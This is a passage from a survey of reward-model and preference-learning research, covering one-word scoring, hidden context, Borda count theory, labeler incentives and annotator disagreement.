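The reason these replies scored well is less clear. Christian and colleagues suggest that the model may penalize negative sentiment even where the question calls for it, which would favor a non-committal answer to "worst". The winning strings were also mostly ungrammatical and full of cheerfulness and self-praise, and one ended with "This famous response WINS!" The search therefore doesn't show whether noting the question's lack of context raised a reply's score.

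On factual questions, reward models tend to penalize qualification. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and found that the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the hedge was on the correct answer. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the unhedged one, although the hedged one is less misleading. Longer replies leave room to qualify an answer, but a reward model may not score the qualification sensibly.

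### Evidence from models that write answers

Researchers have studied the effect of restricted answers much more thoroughly in language models that write them than in reward models that score them. A model writing a short answer has to decide what to leave out, while a reward model receives a finished answer. The writing experiments can therefore show what a short format removes from an answer, but not how a reward model would score what is left.

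In *Phare*, a set of safety tests, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 language models questions based partly on satire and other false stories. Some instructions were neutral, and others asked for brevity, for example "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity significantly affected 11 of the models, lowering their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%.

Le Jeune and colleagues asked models which country planned to send elite units to France if a particular party won an election. A model can answer with the name of a country, but it needs at least a sentence to explain that no such plan exists. They suggest that short answers leave too little room for the justification needed to reject a false claim. They asked for short answers, which is a milder restriction than asking for single words.

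The best-known experiment on questions of value uses the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents must agree or disagree with each one, with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, first gave ten language models the propositions and the four permitted answers without insisting that they choose one. Four models never chose, and a fifth chose only once. The team read 100 of the replies that broke the format. Only 6 were refusals, while 63 argued both sides, a considered answer that the questionnaire would have discarded.

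The team then compared forced choices with open-ended writing in two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. In the open-ended version, the team asked the models to write, for example, a blog post about the proposition, and again told them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in open-ended writing. Mistral 7B made the same switch on 23. No proposition moved the other way, so the format seems to have pushed answers in one direction rather than just adding noise.

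There are two reasons not to treat the longer answers as the models' real views. First, they were also unstable. Small changes to the open-ended prompt reversed the stance at least once on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral. Second, the open-ended prompts supplied a purpose, such as a blog or a podcast, that the multiple-choice prompts lacked, so either the length of the answer or its context could have caused the reversals between short and long answers.

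Later work has not settled how much the format matters. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports notable differences between ratings on a five-point scale and open-ended answers. For two of its models, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2, the ratings matched the open-ended answers least well in English. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, concludes from a review of earlier studies that forced choices systematically change models' answers, but that researchers dispute in which direction. Some of those studies found similar results in both formats.

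*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the restricted format on practical grounds. It uses the same 62 propositions to collect millions of responses, which would be too expensive with open-ended answers. It accepts that the format misses nuance, but cites evidence that models lean the same way politically across different questionnaires. This defence is reasonable when the aim is to find a model's general leaning, but it gives less support to conclusions about any single answer, including the rank of a single word.

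### Does a short prompt create the bias or expose it?

If models keep the same leaning in every format, a one-word prompt may only expose an existing bias. Christian and colleagues take roughly this view in their 2026 follow-up. The difference between "love" and "freedom" was already in the base models, so it did not originate in the reward models. The searches for longer strings also produced the same general patterns as the single tokens, which they call "preliminary evidence" that the findings extend to longer text. For example, a name for Jewish people appeared in the lowest-scoring strings for both "greatest" and "worst".

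The largest test of the one-word format also gives this view some support. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." then repeated them without the second sentence. "Oak" made up 94% of the tree answers with the limit and 95% without it, and "blue" made up 81% of the colour answers with the limit and 77% without it. Parikh concludes that the limit does not create the models' tendency to give the same answers.

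But these models, too, were writing answers rather than scoring them, and the questions were about neutral categories. A word like "oak" is rarely used as an insult, so the averaging argument would not predict a change there. Even so, the ranking of models by how unusual their answers were matched only moderately between the two formats (a correlation of 0.58). When asked for a painter in one word, the models most often answered "Picasso", but without the limit their most common answer was Vincent van Gogh.

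The evidence from reward models is limited. All 54 prompts in the follow-up required a one-word answer, including those used to compare the base models, so they can't show whether the difference would change without that requirement. The longer searches covered only one reward model and looked only for extremes. In Elle's results on dialect, isolated tokens scored well but whole passages did not, which shows that scores for single words can be misleading.

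The two views are partly compatible. In the invented example, the score of −2.8 reflects the fact that the term appeared mostly as abuse in the model's training data. That would affect scores for any prompt that leaves the term's use open, as many ordinary prompts do. But the model wouldn't necessarily give −2.8 to a history lesson containing the term. One-word scores are reasonable evidence of a reward model's defaults, but much weaker evidence of how it scores the same words in context.

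### Scoring the same words alone and in sentences

An experiment could separate these possibilities by scoring the same words alone and in sentences whose purpose is known. The words would include names of groups, sexual terms, and words such as "gravity" that people and reward models ranked very differently. For each word, some people would write sentences that teach, praise, insult or quote, and others would confirm each sentence's purpose.

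To make the scores comparable, every reply would answer the same prompt, perhaps "Write anything you like", so that c(x) cancels. Each sentence would also appear twice, once with the term and once with a neutral control word in its place. Subtracting one score from the other would remove most of the effect of the sentence's length and style.

Suppose the control word is worth 0 in every use, and the term has the values from the invented example, with 80% of its appearances in the training data abusive. The explanations then predict different gaps between the term and the control:

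| Explanation | In a lesson | As abuse | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lone score averages over uses | +2 | −4 | −2.8 |
| The model penalizes the term itself | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| One-word replies are too unfamiliar to score sensibly | +2 | −4 | Unpredictable |

A real reward model would probably show a mixture. For instance, a gap of −1 in lessons would mean that context helped but some penalty on the term remained. Interpreting the scores would also require ratings from people, because a low score is a fault only if readers think the sentence deserves a higher one.

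No one appears to have published a comparison of the scores a reward model gives the same response when a word in it teaches in one context and insults in another. The closest test is in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, which changed only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. The paper also found that the reward model gave higher scores to responses tailored to the prompt. So the score of a fixed piece of text does change with its context.

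*Rejected Dialects* instead had 17 reward models pick from pairs of complete texts, which supply the surrounding words that a single token lacks. But it compared dialects, so it can't show how a score changes when the same word is used differently.

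## What does a single score become when people judge from contexts the model cannot see?

The invented term from earlier is worth +2 in a lesson and −4 as abuse, and 70% of its uses are educational, so its average value is 0.2, below the bland word's 0.5. But a reward model learns from judges' choices rather than from these values. If each judge has one use in mind, and for 70% of them it is a lesson, then 70% choose the term over the bland word. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this split scores the term ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, above the bland word, which reverses the order of their averages.

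*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a reward model's scores represent when people judge from contexts the model cannot see. Its theory covers every kind of hidden context.

### Utility with a hidden variable

Standard preference learning assumes that each response a has one utility u(a), a number for how good it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace this with u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. A judge in context z picks the response with the higher utility in that context, or flips a coin if the two are equal. The context varies from one judgement to the next, and the dataset keeps only the choice. The chance that a beats b in the data is therefore

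p(a, b) = the share of contexts in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), plus half the share in which they are equal.

Several problems that researchers had studied separately take this form. If annotators have different tastes, z is the annotator's identity, which is lost when developers pool everyone's choices. If annotators follow different instructions, or read the same instructions differently, z is the rule each of them applied. z can also be a fact available to the person but not to the model, such as the date. When people make mistakes, z is a random slip that makes a response look better or worse to the judge than it normally would.

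Datasets that combine several objectives are another case. The team studied one, HH-RLHF, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained one reward model on each kind of label and a third on both. They then tested all three on pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%.

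Pooling two objectives does much less damage when the prompt reveals which one applies, so the team had to hide the context to get this result. In the original data, harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels, so the prompt revealed which rule the annotator had used, and the combined model applied that rule. To remove this cue, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction.

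### The Borda count theorem

The main theorem involves the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. Suppose five people vote on three colours. Three put blue first and red second, and the other two put red first and blue last. Red wins by 7 points to 6, although a majority likes blue best.

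Five voters each compare every colour with its two rivals, so each colour has ten contests. Red wins 70% of its contests and blue wins 60%. A response's Borda count is this win rate, its average chance of beating another response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts.

The proof starts from the point where training can no longer improve the fit, because a small change to any one score would not lower the loss. For response a, this happens when

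Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over every other response c. The left side adds up a's predicted chances of winning and the right side its actual ones. The fitted model may be wrong about individual pairs, but it gets each response's overall win rate right. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the response that wins more often must have the higher score.

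*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues added the link to hidden context.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of responses, and freedom to give each response any score. If pairs are sampled unevenly, wins against the most frequently sampled responses count for more. The freedom to set every score separately is a bigger idealization, because a neural network produces all its scores from one set of weights. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that a reward model of restricted form can violate unanimity, giving the lower score to a response that every annotator prefers. Those proofs rely on specially constructed cases, so they don't show how often large networks do this.

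Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a simulation whose results closely matched the theorem. They numbered responses from 0 to 1. A response below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. A response at 0.8 or above had a utility of twice its number in half of all contexts and zero in the rest, so its average utility still equalled its number. Ordinary training produced scores that tracked Borda count instead of average utility. For example, response 0.9 has an average utility of 0.9 but wins only half its comparisons, the same share as response 0.4.

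### A college-aid assistant

The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most of the users are well off and would rather see something else. Suppose the numbers are as follows:

| Users | Share | Aid information | Other content |
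|---|---|---|---|
| Well off | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Expected utility | | 2 | 0.8 |
| Share who choose it | | 20% | 80% |

Expected utility is the average utility across contexts, weighted by how common each context is. Aid information has the higher expected utility, at 0.2 × 10 = 2 against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the other content. But 80% of users choose the other content, so its score is higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. A policy trained on these scores would learn to mention the grant less, which would help most users slightly but hurt the students who need it much more.

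Comparisons record which response won, not by how much. If the grant were worth 10,000 to each poor student, its expected utility would be 2,000, but every user would make the same choice as before, so the gap would still be 1.39. If the developer had collected honest numerical ratings and fitted them by least squares, the scores would have been 2 and 0.8. But such ratings are hard to collect because people struggle to rate consistently.

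It might seem that the trouble here is simply an outvoted minority. The paper has a second example in which the majority is right about every pair and the scores are still wrong:

| Response | Utility | Expected utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 60% of contexts, otherwise 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 in 90% of contexts, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | always 2 | 2 | 25% |

A beats B and C 60% of the time each. B usually loses to A but beats C 90% of the time, so its average win rate is higher than A's. (The paper also counts each response as tying with itself, which changes the win rates but not their order.) B gets the highest score, even though A is better on average and usually beats both B and C.

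Without C, A comes first, so the order of A and B depends on which other responses the developer happened to include. Halpern and colleagues regard this as a particular problem for language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Adding ten rewordings of C would widen B's lead even if people's opinions of A and B stayed the same. The researchers describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as duplicates.

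### Why more comparisons don't help

Suppose A is always worth 0, while B is worth 3 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half. B is then better by 1 on average. If B's values are instead 1 and −3, it is worse by 1 on average. In both cases half the judges choose B, so no method that receives only their choices can distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair to prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of expected utilities, even from unlimited comparisons.

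Bradley–Terry fitting gives A and B equal scores in both cases, as it would if nobody cared which response they got. If half the users of the college assistant were poor, aid information would have an expected utility of 5 and other content 0.5, yet their scores would be equal and would not distinguish strong disagreement from indifference. More comparisons would only estimate the 50% preference rate more precisely.

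*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, giving the most weight to the pairs compared most often. But context can be lost even when the assumption holds and the model fits the data perfectly. Two scores can reproduce any split between two responses, so in the college-aid case the reward model matches users' 80% to 20% split exactly and still ranks the responses in the wrong order by expected utility.

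*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about judges who examine some pairs more carefully than others. How closely a judge reads a pair is also context the model cannot see. The paper proves that uneven attention can make the fitted scores wrong even with unlimited data, and that a more flexible model doesn't fix them.

One comparison from each annotator cannot distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, however many annotators there are. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences, if those preferences meet certain structural conditions. The second comparison helps because it shows which preferences occur together in one person. They also mention another kind of data, the time people take to choose, which may indicate how strongly they feel.

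Another option is to measure the strength of preferences directly. Whitfill (2025) proves in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons alone can't reliably identify the model people would like best, because they don't show whether correcting a fact on one prompt matters more than improving the style on another. He collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a better response, and adding them to training improved results on benchmarks. Willingness to pay has a weakness in the college-aid case, though, because the students with the greatest need have the least money.

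In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) still use ordinary comparisons, but learn a set of reward functions or policies from them instead of one. They call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy agrees with all the same comparisons and at least one more. They prove that when the data has no noise, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto optimal, so a complete search for Pareto optimal policies would find it.

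The search goes through the comparisons one at a time in random order, keeping only the candidates that agree with each. If a poor student's choice comes first, the search keeps the candidates that favour aid information, even though nothing in the data identifies the student as poor. The theorem holds in one direction only, since a Pareto-optimal policy need not be best for any real group. Choosing from the set also requires some knowledge of the user, which is the context that was missing.

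### The incentive to misreport

If fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote, annotators may have reasons to vote tactically. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is well known for giving voters such reasons. In the colour example, red beat blue by 7 points to 6. If two of blue's three supporters falsely rank red last, red drops to 5 points and blue wins. An annotator could similarly lower a reward model's score for a strong rival to their preferred response by marking the rival as the loser against plainly worse responses.

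*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that labelers can gain by misreporting their preferences under two newer methods designed for people who disagree. Under one of these methods, a single labeler can in the worst case make the policy almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including the labeler, cares about.

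The team proved that with k labelers, any method that always makes honesty the best strategy can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a voting rule with this property must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed candidates. The team's own method takes a median across labelers and nearly removes the incentive to misreport, but only under extra assumptions about the available policies.

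These are worst cases. To label tactically, a person needs a stake in the resulting policy and some idea of how others will vote. Hired labelers may have neither, but voters on a public site like Arena, whose leaderboard also comes from a Bradley–Terry fit, could have more of both.

### The case for Borda count

In many situations, Borda count ranks responses in the same order as expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this happens when hidden context adds noise to each response's utility, drawn independently from the same distribution. The distribution has to meet a mild condition, which the normal and uniform distributions satisfy. Errors from ordinary carelessness may come close to this kind of noise. Income in the college-aid case does not, because it changes the value of aid information far more than the value of other content.

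Where the two rules disagree, expected utility isn't obviously the better one. Borda count in effect replaces each utility with its rank in that person's own list, so one person's favourite response, with a utility of 10,000, counts no more than another person's favourite, with a utility of 10. This hurts the poor students, but it also prevents a few people with extreme views from outweighing everyone else, a danger that Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, while critics say it rewards blandness.

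*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) says Borda count has strong guarantees, including that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. But Borda count does not always respect majorities, as the example with A, B and C shows. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this matters less in practice than it seems. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, and the paper proves that with such data, a response that beats every other response gets the highest score.

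That defence is weaker than it sounds, because with one label per pair, a single annotator decides which response wins, and that annotator may be in an unusual context. For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the labels with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. This puts A first in the three-way example but leaves the college-aid result unchanged, because the majority there prefers other content.

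### How much average utility can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much utility a training method can lose. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, users get a third of the average utility they could have had.

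Their users have utilities between 0 and 1 and sometimes choose against their own preferences. Each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, in which a user with utility function u chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means more consistent choices. (This β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty in RLHF.) With β = 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99.3% of the time.

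The noise reveals a little about how strong people's preferences are, because people err less often when they care more. But the sigmoid flattens out, so strong preferences still count for too little. Suppose β is 5 and about 9% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 91% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.04. The two groups then balance exactly, and every pair of responses splits 50–50. The special response has a higher average utility than the others, about 0.092 compared with 0.036, but with many responses to choose from, no method could find it from these comparisons except by luck.

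From this kind of population, Gölz and colleagues derive a minimum distortion for any method that gets one comparison per user:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. RLHF without a limit on how far the policy can move simply picks the response with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is worse than this minimum but no more than the square of it, about 6.4. Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains the policy on pairwise preferences without a scalar score, achieves the minimum.

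RLHF can do far worse when the policy has to stay close to its starting model. In an example Gölz and colleagues construct, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response c, which the starting model almost never produces. The policy is effectively left to choose between a, which most users like a little, and b, which a tiny minority loves. Both usually lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because that minority prefers it so strongly, so b gets the higher score and the policy learns to produce it. The loss grows exponentially with β. Here a small group with strong preferences benefits from the scoring, the opposite of what happened to the poor students.

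The example depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the starting model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues left open how RLHF performs when the two match, and *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* finds that it can then produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. A mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can get close to a match by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own responses, but has less assurance of one when reusing a public dataset of other models' responses.

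## How often does context change which answer people prefer?

A single score misleads only where people in different contexts would choose different answers. The usual evidence that this happens often is annotator disagreement. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) say that annotators choosing between two responses agree about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. They link the low agreement to missing context, such as the user's identity or goals.

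### Where the 65% figure comes from

Pitis and colleagues cite two sources. One is AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark whose makers had four people judge each of about 650 pairs of responses. Each person's choice matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the project behind the data, reports 66% for a similar comparison.

The rate at which one person matches the majority of three others can be higher than the rate at which two people agree. If every pair of responses splits people 74 to 26, one person matches the majority of three others 66% of the time but matches another individual only 62% of the time (0.74² + 0.26²). If people are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the two rates are equal. So two of AlpacaEval's raters probably agreed between 61% and 66% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer response matched the majority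 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as a person did.

The other source, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), defines agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges give the same verdict. Researchers can compute it with or without ties, which changes what counts as a good score, because random guessing succeeds a third of the time with ties and half the time without them.

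Other teams have found similar rates of agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and a second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Repeated ratings in five languages matched 67.4% of the time on average in *Aya Model* (2024).

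Newer agreement figures are no higher. Experts comparing long research reports agreed 71.4% of the time in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). People choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed only 56.0% of the time in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026). Some recent datasets can't be used to measure agreement. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) points out that HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, was released without the items that had high disagreement.

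### Other reasons for disagreement

People also sometimes change their preference when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight.

If that instability is random, two people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time. Carelessness and near-ties could then explain almost all the disagreement between people who agree 65% of the time. This comparison is rough, because 75 judgements leave a sampling error of about 5 points and the task of judging responses that draw on a user's history was specialized. The instability may also not be entirely random, since someone may imagine a different purpose on a different day. Still, nobody can attribute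 the 35% disagreement to context without first ruling out noise.

Vague instructions add to the problem. *BeaverTails* (2023), a paper on a safety dataset, traced many disputes between its researchers and annotators to overly simple criteria for harm. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15% after the team changed its approach. The judge's standards are also a kind of context, but a developer can supply them once for a whole dataset.

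Even when the context is stated, people sometimes disagree about which replies are acceptable. The two annotators in *PairPref* (2026) agreed 99% of the time on whether a user's stated preference applied to a situation, but they chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62% of cases. This is a strict test, since one differing reply counts as disagreement.

High agreement among annotators can be misleading, because annotators who all picture the same typical user will agree with one another but may be wrong about everyone else. A better way to test whether context changes preferences is to keep the responses the same and vary the context.

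### Giving the judges context

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) asked three language models which of 3,580 prompts from five datasets needed more context. All three models picked 1,881 of them, just over half.

The models then wrote follow-up questions and possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might ask whether the user has hypertension. Each invented user was a consistent set of answers to about nine questions on average. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

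Three pairs of chatbots answered the prompts, and judges compared their responses under three conditions. In the first, nobody saw the context. In the second, only the judges saw it, and in the third, the chatbots saw it as well. Three people judged each of 100 prompts for every pair and condition, and five language models judged the full set. The table gives the first chatbot's lead over the second in percentage points:

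| Judges | Chatbots | No context | Judges see context | Judges and chatbots see context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | +21 | +9 | +31 |
| People | Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | −15 | −13 | +15 |
| Language models | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| Language models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B | 0 | −10 | +51 |
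| Language models | Gemma 2 27B, Jamba 1.5 Large | +16 | −6 | +28 |

Only the second condition tests whether context changes a preference between the same two responses. Context changed none of the three winners when people judged, but it changed all three when language models did, although one of those contests had been nearly tied. When people judged, the winner changed in two contests only after the chatbots wrote new responses using the context, and that comparison mainly measures how well each chatbot adapts.

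The human result is weaker evidence than it seems that context doesn't affect preferences, because the totals can't show how many individual preferences reversed. If context moves ten people from A to B and ten others from B to A, the totals stay the same.

Agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 points when only the judges saw the context and by 3 to 9 points when the chatbots saw it too, but just one of these six gains was statistically significant. Agreement among the language models rose by 3 to 11 points, and all of those gains were significant.

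Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of judges who sided with the majority on each prompt, so even random choices score high. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%, or somewhat less if they could also declare a tie. The human judges scored 66% to 71% without context and 71% to 76% with it, so their choices were hardly more consistent than chance in either condition. Five language models choosing at random would average about 69%. The models in the study scored 64% to 73% without context and 75% to 81% with it. Context clearly increased agreement among the language models, but the evidence that it did so among people is weak.

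When judges saw context, the share of the reasons they gave for their choices that were based on surface qualities such as style, tone and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. But these judges had to check each response against all the user's answers before choosing, and that step alone may have turned their attention to content.

The team examined whom GPT-4o's answers suited when it knew nothing about the user. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the answers as more relevant to people in Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. The answers also suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. Human ratings of 75 prompts correlated moderately with Gemini's on age (0.65) and culture (0.53), but only weakly on income (0.28), so the finding about income is the least secure.

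### Why annotators disagreed

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) started with pairs of responses that annotators disagreed about and looked for the causes. They used MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

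The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one valid interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
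| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |

"Pretend you are a postgresql server" is one of the prompts with two interpretations. One response described itself as a robust database server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

Such prompts account for about a fifth of the disputes, or roughly 8% of all pairs in MultiPref and 5% in HelpSteer2. Context could play a part in other disputes too. For example, annotators may disagree about technical level because one pictures a beginner and another an expert. They could equally have different tastes, and the researchers had to infer the cause from the text.

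Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect people's differing perspectives and should not be treated as simple noise. The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* make this conclusion less certain. A difference in length may explain why a choice between two answers was close, even if the same person would choose differently next week.

The 2024 reward models the team tested scored the two answers in disputed pairs almost as far apart as those in agreed pairs. For one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, the average gap was 1.57 when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. In theory, an evenly split pair should have a gap near zero. The team also checked whether a small gap could identify disputed pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. A large Gemma-based model from Skywork scored 0.49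 and one from Nvidia scored 0.40.

Automatic judging can also discourage chatbots from asking for missing context. Among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge, the team found six underspecified ones where a chatbot asked the user to clarify. The response that asked for clarification lost five of the six comparisons.

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) separated prompts with one correct answer, such as one asking for the capital of France, from prompts with several, such as one asking for the best season of the year. Three annotators estimated how ten people would vote on each of 150 pairs of responses. A widely downloaded reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates on prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 on the others.

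Less variation in the votes may explain part of the lower correlation on subjective questions, but not all of it, because the model's predicted vote shares were also further off, by 26 points on average compared with 16. The sample was small, though, and the "votes" were guesses about other people.

The team retrained the reward model with a modified loss,

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m),

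where m is 1 if ten simulated judges are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly. The new term asks for a wider gap where people would probably agree. The correlation on prompts with several correct answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and on the others it stayed at 0.80.

### Toxicity ratings with and without the conversation

Research on toxic comments tests the effect of context more directly, because researchers can show people the same comment with and without the surrounding conversation. For example, "Keep the hell out" looks hostile on its own but harmless as a reply to a comment asking for the title of "that 'hell out' movie".

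Context seems to change people's judgments only rarely. For *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues had two separate groups rate 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The majority label differed for 13 comments (5.2%). The group that saw the context rated nine of these toxic and four harmless.

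That percentage is low because both groups rated most of the 250 comments as harmless. Raters without context labeled 11 comments toxic, and raters with context labeled 16. At least one group labeled 20 comments toxic, and the label changed for 13 of those. Context therefore mattered in a large share of the cases where toxicity was in question, although some of the changes may simply reflect differences between the two groups of raters.

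A larger follow-up supports the low overall figure. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) collected new ratings for 10,000 news comments from raters who were shown the previous comment. The yes-or-no toxicity label stayed the same for 94.7% of the comments. The share of raters who called a comment toxic changed for 33.9%, usually downward, but small changes could easily occur by chance because ten people rated each comment the first time and five others the second.

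The effect was bigger for Twitter posts. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes an experiment by Menini and colleagues in which annotators labeled 18% of about 8,000 tweets abusive when they saw the tweets alone, and 10% when they also saw the earlier messages. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) examined every label that changed, about 12% of the total. They judged that context caused 55% of the changes and annotators' mistakes caused 31%. In the other 14%, the comment was unclear with or without context. By that count, context changed about 7% of all labels.

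These results are strong evidence that context doesn't usually decide how people judge a piece of language. Most comments were plainly harmless, and raters could see that without reading the conversation. The evidence applies only partly to chatbot answers, because a rater of comments makes an absolute judgement, while an annotator often has to choose between two decent responses, where a small consideration can change the choice. The experiments also gave raters little context, often just one earlier comment and nothing about who was speaking.

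Newer studies suggest that the effect depends on the material. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), some posts about Muslims, Black people and women that had seemed harmless alone looked toxic with added conversation, while posts about the other groups tended to change from toxic to harmless. Labelers for *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) were given the ten preceding messages because many private messages could not be interpreted accurately without them. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) reports that most detection systems still classify comments in isolation.

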